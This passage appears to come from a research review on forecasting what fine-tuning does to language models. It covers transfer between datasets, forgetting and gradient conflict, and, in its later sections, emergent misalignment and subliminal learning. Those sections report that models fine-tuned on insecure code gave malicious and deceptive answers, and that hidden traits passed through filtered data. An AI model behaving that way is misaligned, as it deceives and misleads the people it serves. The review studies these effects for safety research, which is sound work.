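In *Merge to Mix*, Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025) tested embedding distance on the harder problem of choosing a mixture of sources. They wanted to find which combination of six training datasets, mostly in Japanese or translated into it, would most improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Japanese skills such as translation and mathematical reasoning. Six datasets can form 63 mixtures, so fine-tuning on every one would take a lot of compute.

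For each skill, they correlated the scores of models trained on the mixtures with several predictors, then averaged the correlations over skills so that differences in difficulty between skills would not affect the result. Cosine similarity between embeddings had a correlation of 0.17 with performance, and straight-line distance had a correlation of −0.14. Both correlations have the expected sign, but each predictor explains only about 2% to 3% of the variation.

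Their own predictor did much better, with a correlation of 0.57. It fine-tunes one model on each dataset, averages the weights of the models whose datasets are in the mixture, and tests the merged model on the target. This takes only six training runs for all 63 mixtures, but unlike an embedding distance, it uses measured performance on the target. The comparison therefore shows that the embeddings captured little and that a few training runs can supply a lot of information.

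*DataProphet* (2026) studied models that take both images and text. Across seven families of tasks, intuitive similarity between tasks did not reliably predict transfer, which depended more on the particular dataset than on the kind of task. If that also holds for text models, the task-type baseline that did so well with BERT and RoBERTa may be weaker for newer models.

*DataProphet* proposes a method that needs no training and combines the similarity between source and target with the source's perplexity and diversity. Perplexity and diversity describe the source alone, so the method could predict well even if similarity contributed little. Its accuracy is therefore not by itself evidence that dataset distance predicts transfer.

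### When a matching topic misleads

Based on direct tests of Llama 3.2 3B, Krishna and colleagues argue that output length and label balance often matter more than topic. Flipkart, Amazon and IMDB are sets of reviews to classify by sentiment, and Pile is a set of texts to classify as toxic or not. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Fine-tuned on | GSM8K (maths) | Flipkart | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
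| Nothing | 9.78 | 63.55 | 51.45 |
| Goat (arithmetic) | 13.42 | 57.85 | 53.00 |
| Magicoder (code) | 19.18 | 70.90 | 51.15 |
| MNLI in English (entailment) | 9.33 | 5.85 | 53.50 |
| Pile (toxicity) | 12.66 | 83.90 | 51.00 |
| Amazon (reviews) | 12.97 | 39.95 | 69.05 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 12.78 | 85.55 | 91.45 |
| Flipkart (reviews) | 14.59 | 92.65 | 77.15 |

Training on Amazon reviews lowered accuracy on Flipkart reviews by 23.6 points, while training on IMDB reviews raised it by 22 points. Toxicity data, which is unrelated to product reviews, raised it by 20.35. Neither topic nor task type would have predicted these results.

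Label balance could explain these results. About 81% of Flipkart's reviews are positive, so a model that always predicted "positive" would score about 81%, close to the results after training on IMDB or Pile. Amazon's labels are the ratings from one to five stars, in equal shares, so a model trained on it learns different labels in different proportions. MNLI has three labels, including "neutral", and only 4.9% of Flipkart reviews are neutral. A model that predicted "neutral" for nearly every review would score about 5%, and the MNLI-trained model scored 5.85%.

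The team also tested label balance by training on a balanced version of Flipkart, with a larger share of negative reviews, which cut accuracy on IMDB by about 19 points. This is the best evidence in the study, because the topic stayed the same. IMDB is half positive and half negative, so the balanced version was the closer match, but it did worse. The result therefore doesn't show that matching the target's balance helps.

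The team suggests that the model used review length as a shortcut. Negative reviews on Flipkart tend to be longer than positive ones, and the model trained on the balanced version classified more IMDB reviews as negative. A distance based on label shares alone would have predicted the wrong direction.

For toxicity, the effect of balancing is unclear. When the study compares the two Flipkart versions, it reports 39.10% for the original and 50.05% for the balanced one, but its main results list 49.10% for the original. If 49.10% is right, balancing made almost no difference.

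The main evidence for output length comes from GSM8K, where Magicoder, with its longer answers, helped more than Goat. The team found that after fine-tuning on one kind of generation task, models usually wrote answers whose length fell between that of their earlier answers and that of the new data, so a model trained on Goat could well stop too early. But Magicoder and Goat differ in much more than length. For example, code also requires several steps of reasoning. The team didn't train on versions of one dataset that differed only in answer length, which would have separated the two explanations.

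One study measured how similar datasets were in meaning, using a small sentence encoder called MiniLM, and in writing style. Neither measure consistently tracked how much training on classification datasets improved GSM8K accuracy. MNLI was very similar to MetaMath, a maths training set, by both measures, yet training on MNLI barely changed GSM8K accuracy. Training on Flipkart raised it by 4.81 points, even though Flipkart's style was very different from MetaMath's.

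The study gives no correlation for either similarity measure, and it doesn't test output length or label balance as predictors in the same way. It therefore shows that similarity can fail badly as a predictor, but not how often it fails or whether length and balance would predict better on new targets.

Another result in the study suggests that much of this transfer comes from learning how to answer. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 90.95% on Flipkart and 14.11% on GSM8K with just three worked examples in the prompt. This is better than the 3B model did on Flipkart after training on any other dataset, and better than it did on GSM8K after training on most of them. The 3B model had no instruction tuning, so training on almost any source could teach it something about the expected answer format. In source-then-target training, the second stage teaches that format anyway, so some of these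 large gains and losses would probably disappear.

Wrong labels also made little difference. The team trained one model on Amazon reviews with correct labels and another on the same reviews with deliberately wrong ones. The correctly labeled model scored 15.85% on Flipkart and 48.65% on IMDB, compared with 16.75% and 48.80% for the other. An embedding of the reviews alone would correctly treat the two sources as equivalent, whereas a gradient comparison would probably place them far apart. This is the reverse of the swapped-label example, where the labels determine the result. The reason may be that a model trained on Amazon's star ratings transfers little about sentiment even with correct labels.

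## Predicting forgetting and conflict between tasks

Gradients look like the best way to predict what fine-tuning will damage, because the sign of the dot product between two tasks' gradients shows whether a small training step on one helps or harms the other. Embedding distances and Fisher embeddings have no such sign. Studies of joint training mostly find that gradient conflict poorly predicts the final result, while a study of sequential training finds that it identifies forgotten questions well. Part of the difference is that the joint-training studies measure accuracy on new examples, while the sequential study tests the same questions that supplied the gradients.

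### Conflict between tasks in joint training

In joint training, each step follows the sum of the tasks' gradients, so opposing gradients partly cancel out. Negative transfer occurs when a task ends up worse after joint training than after training alone. Many researchers attributed it to gradients with negative cosine similarity.

That belief led to methods that edit gradients during training. The best known, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part. When g₁ and g₂ have a negative dot product, it replaces g₁ with

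g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

If g₁ is (1, 1) and g₂ is (−2, 1), their dot product is −1 and g₁′ is (0.6, 1.2). Because g₁′ is at right angles to g₂, a small step using g₁′ leaves the second task's loss unchanged to first order.

Some early support for the belief came from multilingual translation. In *Gradient Vaccine*, Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020) trained models with 375 million parameters to translate between English and 25 languages. Every 1,000 steps, they computed a gradient for each language pair on the same 3,000 sentences, so that content couldn't explain differences between the gradients. Languages from the same family had the most similar gradients. They then trained a series of models, each on English-to-French and one other pair, such as English-to-Spanish or English-to-Hindi. French translations scored higher when the other pair's gradients were more similar to the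 French ones.

The experiments didn't test whether gradient similarity improves on predictions made from language family alone. Knowing only that French and Spanish are both Romance languages would probably have given much the same ranking of the partners.

Removing the conflict with PCGrad also helped very little. In a smaller test with four languages, the average score for translating out of English was 22.65 BLEU with PCGrad and 22.48 with ordinary joint training. Interference was large for French, which scored 41.80 when a model trained on it alone and 37.24 in the joint model. Hindi, which had much less data, rose from 5.77 alone to 13.69 in the joint model.

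Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, studied models that write every answer as text, as current language models do. They trained T5 jointly on the GLUE tasks and, in a separate experiment, on nine more varied tasks from DecaNLP. One version of the model had a separate output module for each task, and another shared all its parameters. Joint training helped and hurt tasks by similar amounts in both versions. The average cosine between task gradients was also similar, as expected if gradient conflict predicts interference.

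Other results from the same experiments count against it. Removing the prompts that named the task slightly reduced gradient conflict towards the end of training, but the model did much worse. Its accuracy on RTE, a small entailment task, was 51.0% without prompts and 68.5% with them. As with the swapped-label datasets, the model couldn't tell which task it was given. Reusing the same label words for several tasks also lowered accuracy, with no visible change in conflict.

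### Mueller and colleagues' 2024 test

*Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) compared joint and single-task training at equal training loss. One experiment split a dataset of clothing pictures in half and used the first half as the target task. Training jointly on the second half improved test accuracy on the target, but doing so with the second half's labels shuffled reduced it. Both effects appeared while the training loss was still more than 1,000 times its final value, and they lasted for the rest of training. Similar early gaps appeared in four other settings, including RoBERTa on GLUE. Negative transfer therefore can't simply be a failure to finish fitting the training data.

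They then looked for another property of training that might explain the gaps. They measured sharpness (how much the loss rises when the parameters move slightly), the size of the Fisher information early in training, and gradient covariance, which is how much the gradients of individual examples differ. None of these measures separated the tasks that gained from the tasks that lost. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset split into 20 small classification tasks, joint training gave sharper solutions for every task they compared, including one that lost 8.8 points and one that gained 3.9.

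The last experiment measured gradient conflict directly, as the cosine between a target task's gradient and the combined gradient. It used three target tasks from CIFAR-100, each trained with randomly chosen partners in sets of 2, 5, 10 and 20 tasks. The cosine was computed at every epoch (a full pass through the data) and averaged over 200 batches.

Lower gradient similarity went with higher sharpness, higher early Fisher information and higher gradient covariance. Conflict therefore predicted how much joint training disturbed the target's optimisation, but it had almost no correlation with the target's test accuracy. On one target, fish classification, the set with the lowest gradient similarity gave the best accuracy.

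This is good evidence against a simple rule, but it comes from three image tasks and one small network. The measure is also a flawed test of conflict because the combined gradient includes the target's own gradient, so the cosine falls as the set grows even if no task opposes another. If K tasks have orthogonal gradients of equal length, the cosine is 1/√K, or 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for twenty. Larger sets also contain more training data, which could help the target. Comparing sets of the same size would separate conflict from the number of tasks.

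Conflict between tasks can disturb training without reducing accuracy because the training loss and the loss on new examples have different minima. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and the loss on the target task's small training set is ½(θ − 3)². The loss on new examples is ½(θ − 2)², because the training set is slightly unrepresentative. Training on the target alone ends at θ = 3, where the loss on new examples is 0.5.

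If a second task has the loss ½(θ − 1)², joint training ends at θ = 2, where the two gradients are equal and opposite and their cosine is −1. The target's training loss rises from 0 to 0.5, but its loss on new examples falls to 0. If the second task's loss were ½(θ − 7)², joint training would end at θ = 5 with the same cosine, but the target's loss on new examples would be 4.5, so the second task would hurt transfer instead of helping it.

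### Which questions a model forgets

In sequential training, a developer often wants to know whether the model will still answer specific questions it now gets right. The forecast can use the gradients of those same questions, so it doesn't have to account for differences between training data and new examples.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, measured forgetting in three Qwen models and two Llama models on MMLU, MedQA (medical exam questions), ARC-Challenge and CSQA (commonsense questions). For each benchmark, they fine-tuned each model on the questions it got wrong, then counted how many of its previously correct answers it had forgotten.

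For each question the model had answered correctly, they computed the dot product between its gradient and the gradient of the training set. Using only the questions with negative dot products, they compared the most negative third, whose gradients oppose the training most strongly, with the least negative third, whose dot products are close to zero. Confusingly, they call the most negative third "Sim" and the least negative third "Dissim". Each cell below gives the percentage forgotten in the least negative third, then in the most negative third.

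| Model | MMLU | MedQA | ARC-Challenge | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.4 / 48.9 | 20.6 / 62.8 | 1.0 / 23.2 | 3.7 / 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0 / 37.9 | 0.0 / 54.6 | 2.0 / 56.4 | 0.0 / 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9 / 36.0 | 1.2 / 46.0 | 0.0 / 5.1 | 0.0 / 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0 / 58.6 | 0.0 / 42.2 | 6.6 / 100 | 10.1 / 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 / 33.2 | 11.1 / 12.6 | 0.4 / 25.9 | 0.0 / 13.6 |

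Forgetting was higher in the most negative third in all 20 combinations, although the gap was only 1.5 points for Llama 3B on MedQA. On MMLU, Qwen 1.5B forgot 137 questions in the most negative third and 4 in the least negative third.

The size of the dot product helps predict which questions a model will forget, but the sign helps very little. The group sizes imply that about 840 of the 877 MMLU questions that Qwen 1.5B had answered correctly had negative dot products, yet it forgot only 188. A negative dot product means that the loss will rise, but the answer often stays the same. The published counts imply an AUC of about 0.8 for ranking questions by the size of the dot product, assuming the model forgot few of the 37 or so questions with positive dot products.

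Correcting for gradient conflict during training also reduced forgetting, which suggests that conflict is a cause. At each update, Yang and colleagues froze every parameter whose gradients on the new and old questions had opposite signs. When they used all the old questions to choose which parameters to freeze, the models forgot none of them and learned at least as many new ones as without freezing. In a fairer test, they used only half of the old questions to make this choice. Qwen 1.5B then forgot 10.9% of the other half on MMLU, compared with 26.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 14.4% when they mixed old questions into the training data.

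The choice of optimizer also affects how much a model forgets. In the same MMLU experiment, Qwen 1.5B learned 25% of the new questions and forgot 21% of the old ones with plain gradient descent. With momentum, which averages recent gradients, it learned 50% and forgot 51%. With Adam, it learned 95% and forgot 23%. All three runs start from the same gradients, so a raw dot product computed at the start would give the same forecast for each.

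### Would confidence predict the same questions?

Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the model's confidence in its answers would pick out the same questions. It might well, because they used the raw dot product, which depends on the length of each question's gradient, and that length depends on how unsure the model is.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to one two-option question a probability of 0.55, and the right answer to another 0.99. Its errors are 0.45 and 0.01, so if the questions are otherwise alike, the first question's gradient is 45 times as long and its dot product with the training gradient is 45 times as large. The first answer is also much easier to change, because its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), need to fall by only 0.2 before the model switches, compared with 4.6 for the second. Ranking questions by confidence could therefore reproduce the table above even if training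 opposed every question equally. A fair test would compare questions the model answers with similar confidence, or check whether adding the dot product improves a forecast that already uses confidence.

The published totals allow a rough version of this comparison between benchmarks. Ranking each model's four benchmarks by how negative their total dot product is gives a rank correlation with the share forgotten of 0.44, averaged over the five models. Ranking them by how low the model's accuracy was before training gives 0.48. Neither figure is precise with only four benchmarks per model, but the gradients show no advantage over starting accuracy, which the developer already has.

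Guessing also complicates the counts. Harmon and colleagues subtract the forgetting expected by chance, which they estimate as follows:

chance forgetting = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

Here a is accuracy before training, b is accuracy after it and k is the number of options. The first factor estimates the share of questions that the model got right by luck. Qwen 1.5B forgot 188 MMLU questions and learned 168, so its accuracy fell only from 56.4% to 55.1%. The forgotten questions are 12.1% of the benchmark, and subtracting the 6.5% that the formula attributes to chance leaves 5.6%. This probably corrects too much, because the formula assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. These models always gave their most likely answer, so they may repeat the same guess.

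Llama 1B is a more serious case. Before training, it answered 25% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Harmon and colleagues' formula implies that it had almost nothing to forget, yet it lost 154 of its 316 correct answers, including all 91 in the most negative third.

The answer letters may explain this. A model that favours one letter is right mainly when that letter is correct, and the training set then consists mostly of questions with other answers. Training pushes the model away from the letter it favours, so the gradients conflict and the model gets questions wrong that it used to get right, even though it has lost no knowledge. If that is what happened, the gradient conflict reflected a real difference in how often each letter is correct.

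### What the map of forgetting offers a forecaster

Harmon and colleagues mapped forgetting by comparing models' performance on 12 public benchmarks before and after four kinds of further training. They divided the benchmarks into nearly 100 subject areas, then sorted these into nine groups in which performance tended to drop together. They didn't test any distance measure, but their map shows which simple facts predict forgetting without one.

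The amount of training data, the size of the model and the kind of knowledge all helped predict forgetting. Instruction-tuned models forgot little when they were then trained on small sets of worked reasoning, and larger models mostly forgot less. Culture and general knowledge suffered most after both instruction tuning and reasoning training. None of these predictors requires comparing the training data with the benchmark.

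These facts were much less useful for large reasoning datasets, where no single factor explained the results. The OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on a narrow range of data, forgot a lot across the benchmarks, while the OpenThinker models, trained on a broader mix, had low to moderate forgetting. A distance from the training data to each benchmark might help, but it would also need to predict changes in answer format, because some of the code models answered with a number instead of the option's letter or put their answer inside Python code.

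### Shared components

Another approach compares the parts of the model that two tasks rely on. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compares these parts for sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, with two datasets for each task. The models were GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B.

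To find the connections that matter for each task, they hid key information in the input, such as the word that carries the sentiment, and estimated how much the resulting change in each connection would affect the output. A connection's score is the absolute value of the dot product between the change in its activations and the output's gradient. They kept the 400 highest-scoring connections for each task and measured the overlap between two tasks as the share of these connections they have in common.

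Fine-tuning on one kind of task generally harmed performance on the others, and the paper reports that harm increased with overlap in every model, with a correlation of 0.5 for GPT-2. The pair-by-pair figures in the appendix give a weaker result. Across the 24 pairs of unlike tasks, the Pearson correlation between overlap and harm is 0.55 for Qwen2, 0.26 for Llama 3.2, about zero for GPT-2 and −0.28 for Llama 2.

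For Llama 3.2, the choice of source dataset predicts harm better than overlap does. Fine-tuning on sentiment datasets cut scores on the other tasks by 53% to 99%, while fine-tuning on any other dataset cut them by 2% to 29%. Average overlap was almost the same for the two groups, at 29% and 28%, but the choice of source accounts for about 93% of the variation in harm across these pairs. Sentiment answers are single words, so the models fine-tuned on them may have learned to give very short answers.

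Like the similarity between Fisher embeddings, overlap doesn't show whether training on one dataset will help or hurt performance on another. In Llama 3.2, the question-answering datasets SQuAD and CoQA shared 31% of their top connections, and training on SQuAD nearly tripled the CoQA score. The sentiment dataset Yelp also shared 31% with CoQA, but training on it cut the CoQA score by 53%. Scores improved for nearly all pairs of similar tasks, whatever their overlap.

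Li and colleagues then tested whether the shared components cause the damage. They froze the components that two tasks shared, fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task, and measured its performance on the second. In all nine cases, the model scored 2% to 84% higher on the second task than it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

This is weak evidence about the shared components in particular. The team did not try freezing the same number of randomly chosen components, which might also have limited the damage. They did not report how well the partly frozen models learned the first task, and a model that learns less will usually forget less. The test covered only two of the four models, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

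### Forecasting from earlier runs

A developer who has already fine-tuned a model on several datasets can forecast forgetting from those runs without computing any distance. The results form a table with one row per training dataset and one column per old example, and each cell records how much the loss on that example rose. The simplest forecast assumes that

rise in loss = strength of the source × fragility of the example

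If each loss increase is exactly the product of one number for the source and one for the example, the table of increases has rank one. Suppose an earlier run raised the losses on three examples by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. If a new source raises the first by 0.3, the forecast increases for the other two are 0.6 and 1.2. Adding a second product of the same kind gives a rank-two table, which can represent some sources harming mainly factual questions and others mainly maths.

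Jin and Ren (2024) found that a low-rank matrix often closely approximates how much a model forgets each old example after learning each new task. They predicted forgetting for unseen tasks by filling in the matrix's missing entries, and their predictions beat those of earlier methods that used a language model to learn how the new tasks and old examples were related in meaning.

Low-rank forecasting is a strong baseline for any distance measure because it can capture both the source's average effect and the examples that most kinds of training disturb. But it requires a table of past runs, and the developer must still fine-tune on the new source and test a few old examples to estimate how strong its effect is. A distance computed before training would be more useful when no such table exists, or when the developer wants to reject a dataset without training on it.

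## Predicting unintended changes in safety and preferences

Changes in a model's safety or preferences are harder to predict than forgetting. A developer who worries about forgetting usually knows which abilities to test, but safety and preferences can change after training on data that looks harmless and has no visible connection to the affected behaviour. Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning are two examples.

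Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. In the first reported case, which Reddy and colleagues summarise, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code that the prompts hadn't asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code when the prompts presented it as teaching material.

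Subliminal learning occurs when a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs, even though they never mention it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers prompt a "teacher" model to have a trait, such as loving cats, and have it write sequences of numbers. They discard any output that refers to the trait and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model without the prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. They then ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is. If it names cats more often than before fine-tuning, it has acquired the trait.

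### Why content distance fails

In both cases, the source (Python code or lists of numbers) looks nothing like the target (questions about everyday life), whether or not training on it changes the answers. A distance also may not place harmful sources closer to the target than harmless ones, because insecure code looks much like secure code, and the teaching version contains the same kind of code as the harmful version. Likewise, a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher both produce only lists of numbers.

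*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that student models imitate their teachers at the level of individual activations, the numbers inside the network, rather than at the level of meaning. This suggests why embeddings of meaning would miss the trait.

Knowing which teacher generated the data isn't enough to predict the effect either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), 60 of 102 teachers gave their trait a probability above 0.99 on the test prompts, but the probability in their students ranged from 0.036 to 0.968. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the random seed used to generate the numbers affected the result much more than the seed used in training. Two random samples from the same teacher can therefore have different effects, and a distance measure would have to detect the difference between them.

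A distance between traits may be more useful than a distance between datasets. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer from each teacher trait to each of the student's possible answers and found that it clusters among similar traits. A developer who knew the hidden trait could use this pattern to guess which other answers would change.

The trait may be identifiable from the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a model's loss on the dataset to guide a search for a description of the trait. In tests on subliminal data mixed with unrelated data, the method named the teacher's trait whenever the mixture still changed the student. The dataset therefore carries information about the trait, even though some models trained on it don't acquire the trait.

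### Adding the dataset's average to the untrained model

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a forecasting task called Data2Behavior and a method that starts from the same average hidden state that an embedding distance uses. The method runs the training examples through the model before training on them and, at each layer, averages the last token's hidden state over the examples, which gives a vector h̄.

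An embedding distance would compare h̄ with the target's average. Wang and colleagues instead ask the untrained model the test questions and add h̄ to its activations a at every layer:

a′ = a + αh̄

The scale α sets the strength of the addition. The forecast is the share of answers that show the behaviour, and the model's parameters do not change. For one dataset on Qwen3-14B, this took 449 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning.

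The test used four datasets that still carried a hidden preference after people and language models had filtered out every visible reference to it. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the preferred animal, place or leader.

| Hidden preference | Untrained model | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |
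| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |

The forecasts for Panda and the UK are close to the real changes. For Reagan, the forecast was a rise of 12.6 points and the real rise was 89.0. For New York, the forecast was also a rise, but the real change was a fall of 72.4 points. All four forecasts lie between 7.2 and 12.6 points. They rank the datasets correctly, but only 0.2 points separate Reagan from Panda and 0.4 separate the UK from New York. A random ranking would also be correct one time in 24.

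The drop in how often the model named New York probably has little to do with the hidden preference, because fine-tuning on a comparison dataset without the preference cut the rate even further, to 0.8%. Something about fine-tuning itself made the model name New York less often, and a summary of the data's content would not capture that. The biased dataset did leave the rate slightly higher than this control did.

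The same method gave the following forecasts for safety. Each figure is the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Training data | Untrained model | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 40.75 | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 40.75 | 52.10 | 44.85 |
| Secure code | 40.75 | 45.05 | 47.85 |
| Insecure code | 40.75 | 44.85 | 45.40 |

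The forecasts for secure and insecure code are almost identical, but this is a weak test of the method because the real rates also barely differ. Secure code did slightly more damage, and emergent misalignment did not show up on this measure. Across the four datasets, the forecasts were wrong by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change.

The choice of α also makes the forecasts look better than they are. Wang and colleagues did not fix it in advance, and reported the best result for scales between 0 and 8. In the published results for the instruction data, "best" seems to have meant the highest rate. With α = 1, the two forecasts would have been 43.25 and 46.90, closer to the truth than the reported figures for α = 2.

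A rule that picks the highest rate can never predict a fall, because the rates it chooses from include the untrained model's (α = 0). If Wang and colleagues used the same rule for preferences, the method could not have predicted the result for New York. A higher rate also does not always show that the data pushes the model towards unsafe answers. For the instructions that include safety topics, subtracting the average (α = −2) raised the unsafe rate to 48.0%, about as much as adding it did. At α = 3 the rate fell to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues note that large scales produce repetitive nonsense.

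Every example in the preference datasets came from a biased source. If only one in ten did, the average would shift about a tenth as far. Wang and colleagues leave such mixtures to future work.

A related method uses persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to a trait such as "evil". *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal to project training data onto these vectors and flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning. The 2025 work also reported that a model's shift along a vector correlated strongly with its expression of the trait, but this shift can only be measured after fine-tuning. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines such vectors with gradients to trace a trait back to training examples. Both methods require someone to name the trait first.

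Other work described as predictive also starts from a model that has finished training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning and identifies a "toxic persona" feature that predicts whether a model will be misaligned. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi et al., 2025) makes a similar comparison without using the training data. These methods can save a developer some testing, but the developer still has to train the model first.

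### Gradients that align with harmful answers

Gradients might show a link between insecure code and harmful answers that embeddings can't. Reddy and colleagues found that, in models already trained on insecure code, similarity to the gradients of harmful answers separated insecure from secure examples, with an AUC of 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral.

A forecaster would have only the models from before fine-tuning, and using those gave scores of 0.552 and 0.431, close to guessing. Even this test used information a forecaster would lack, because the harmful answers came from the fine-tuned models.

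The same technique worked much better as a filter for ordinary instruction data. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradient of each of the 939,343 training examples in Tulu 3, a public dataset, with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe responses from a separate dataset. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients aligned best with those of the unsafe responses and called the rest SafeTulu. They computed the gradients with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not been trained on either dataset.

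They then fine-tuned four models on SafeTulu and on four alternatives, with three seeds each. They measured the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that a model fulfils when someone tries to get around its safety training. Each cell gives the rate on two tests, and lower is better.

| Examples removed | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
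| None | 47.7 / 43.0 | 38.0 / 42.7 | 48.3 / 47.0 | 11.7 / 41.7 |
| Random 20% | 52.0 / 41.7 | 40.0 / 43.3 | 48.0 / 46.0 | 9.7 / 43.7 |
| 20% rated least safe by an LLM judge | 47.3 / 39.7 | 39.0 / 41.7 | 46.3 / 45.7 | 8.7 / 43.3 |
| 20% chosen by an older gradient method | 46.3 / 42.0 | 35.3 / 43.3 | 49.0 / 46.7 | 9.3 / 41.3 |
| 20% chosen for SafeTulu | 37.0 / 36.3 | 30.3 / 39.7 | 41.3 / 43.3 | 7.0 / 37.7 |

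SafeTulu had the lowest rate in all eight comparisons. Compared with random removal, it lowered the rate on the first test by 15 points for Qwen and 2.7 points for the larger Llama. The "up to 22%" in the study's summary is a relative drop, from 47.7 to 37.0 for Qwen. Scores on maths, coding and knowledge tests mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset.

Gradient filtering's advantage over the LLM judge depends on how much data each method removes. For Llama 3.2 1B, the judge did best when it removed 10% of the data, with a rate of 35.0, and did worse than no filtering when it removed 20%. Gradient filtering did best at 20%, with a rate of 30.3. Comparing each method at its best share reduces the gap from 8.7 points to 4.7. Both shares were chosen after seeing the results, so the two best rates are probably a little too low.

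Gradient filtering clearly depended on something other than topic. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three maths subsets, while gradient filtering removed between 7.9% and 19.4%. Length could explain some of the difference. In six of the eleven major subsets, the examples that gradient filtering removed were at least 20% shorter than those it kept. The study has no baseline that removes short examples, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit filtering by length alone would provide.

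Reddy and colleagues suggest that filtering worked with an untrained model because the link between the data and the behaviour was more direct. The unsafe responses were examples of the behaviour they wanted to prevent, whereas insecure code and harmful advice are connected only through what training does to the model. The filter ranks examples within one pool and doesn't forecast how much a whole dataset will weaken a model's safety, although a developer could test whether a dataset's average score predicts this.

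### Overlap between training and test prompts

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, came closer to testing a distance on emergent misalignment. In two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, they measured the overlap between test prompts and training prompts, leaving out the answers. A test prompt's overlap is how much of its activation vector lies in the main directions along which the training prompts vary. For example, if its vector is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the training prompts vary only along the first axis, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

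They tested whether this overlap, measured before fine-tuning, predicted how a test prompt's activations would move during fine-tuning. At the middle layer, using the last token and 128 directions, the overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well the training prompts' shifts could reproduce a test prompt's shift, compared with 3% for random directions. At the final layer it explained only 26%, and averaging over all the prompt's tokens gave 25% or less at both layers.

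This forecast is made before training, but it predicts the similarity between activation shifts, and the team did not test whether overlap also predicts how harmful the answers become. Their training data gives a reason to doubt that it does. They built two datasets from the same chemistry questions on Stack Overflow, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Both caused some broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. An overlap computed from the prompts before training would be the same for both datasets, so it could not predict this difference.

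They also found that activations on the test prompts alone, before fine-tuning, could predict 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in later alignment scores. This is similar to knowing which targets in a transfer matrix improve easily. It helps a developer find the questions most likely to get misaligned answers, but the predictor doesn't use the training data, and fitting it requires a fine-tuned model's scores on some of the questions.

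### When format or training method changes the outcome

Fine-tuning on the same content can have different effects depending on its form. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text linked to misaligned behaviour and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic instructions and responses with the same content did, even in other models. A distance measure based only on subject matter would place the two datasets close together.

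Answer length can have a large effect on recovery from misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned, as in earlier work. About 40 safe examples in the second stage seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted becoming misaligned again in the third.

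Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and training on risky advice misaligned the model again. The result concerns recovery more than the original misalignment, and it comes from one model and mainly one dataset. But it shows that answer length, one of the simple baselines, can produce what looks like an effect of content.

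A distance computed from the data gives the same forecast for every run on the same data, but misalignment also depends on the training method and how much the model learns. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that LoRA training on insecure code activated a misaligned persona in a 32-billion-parameter model, while full fine-tuning on identical data did not. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules and found that runs with a lower training loss were more misaligned. On 320 harmful questions, loss and alignment score had a correlation of 0.84.

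### Similarity to the safety training data

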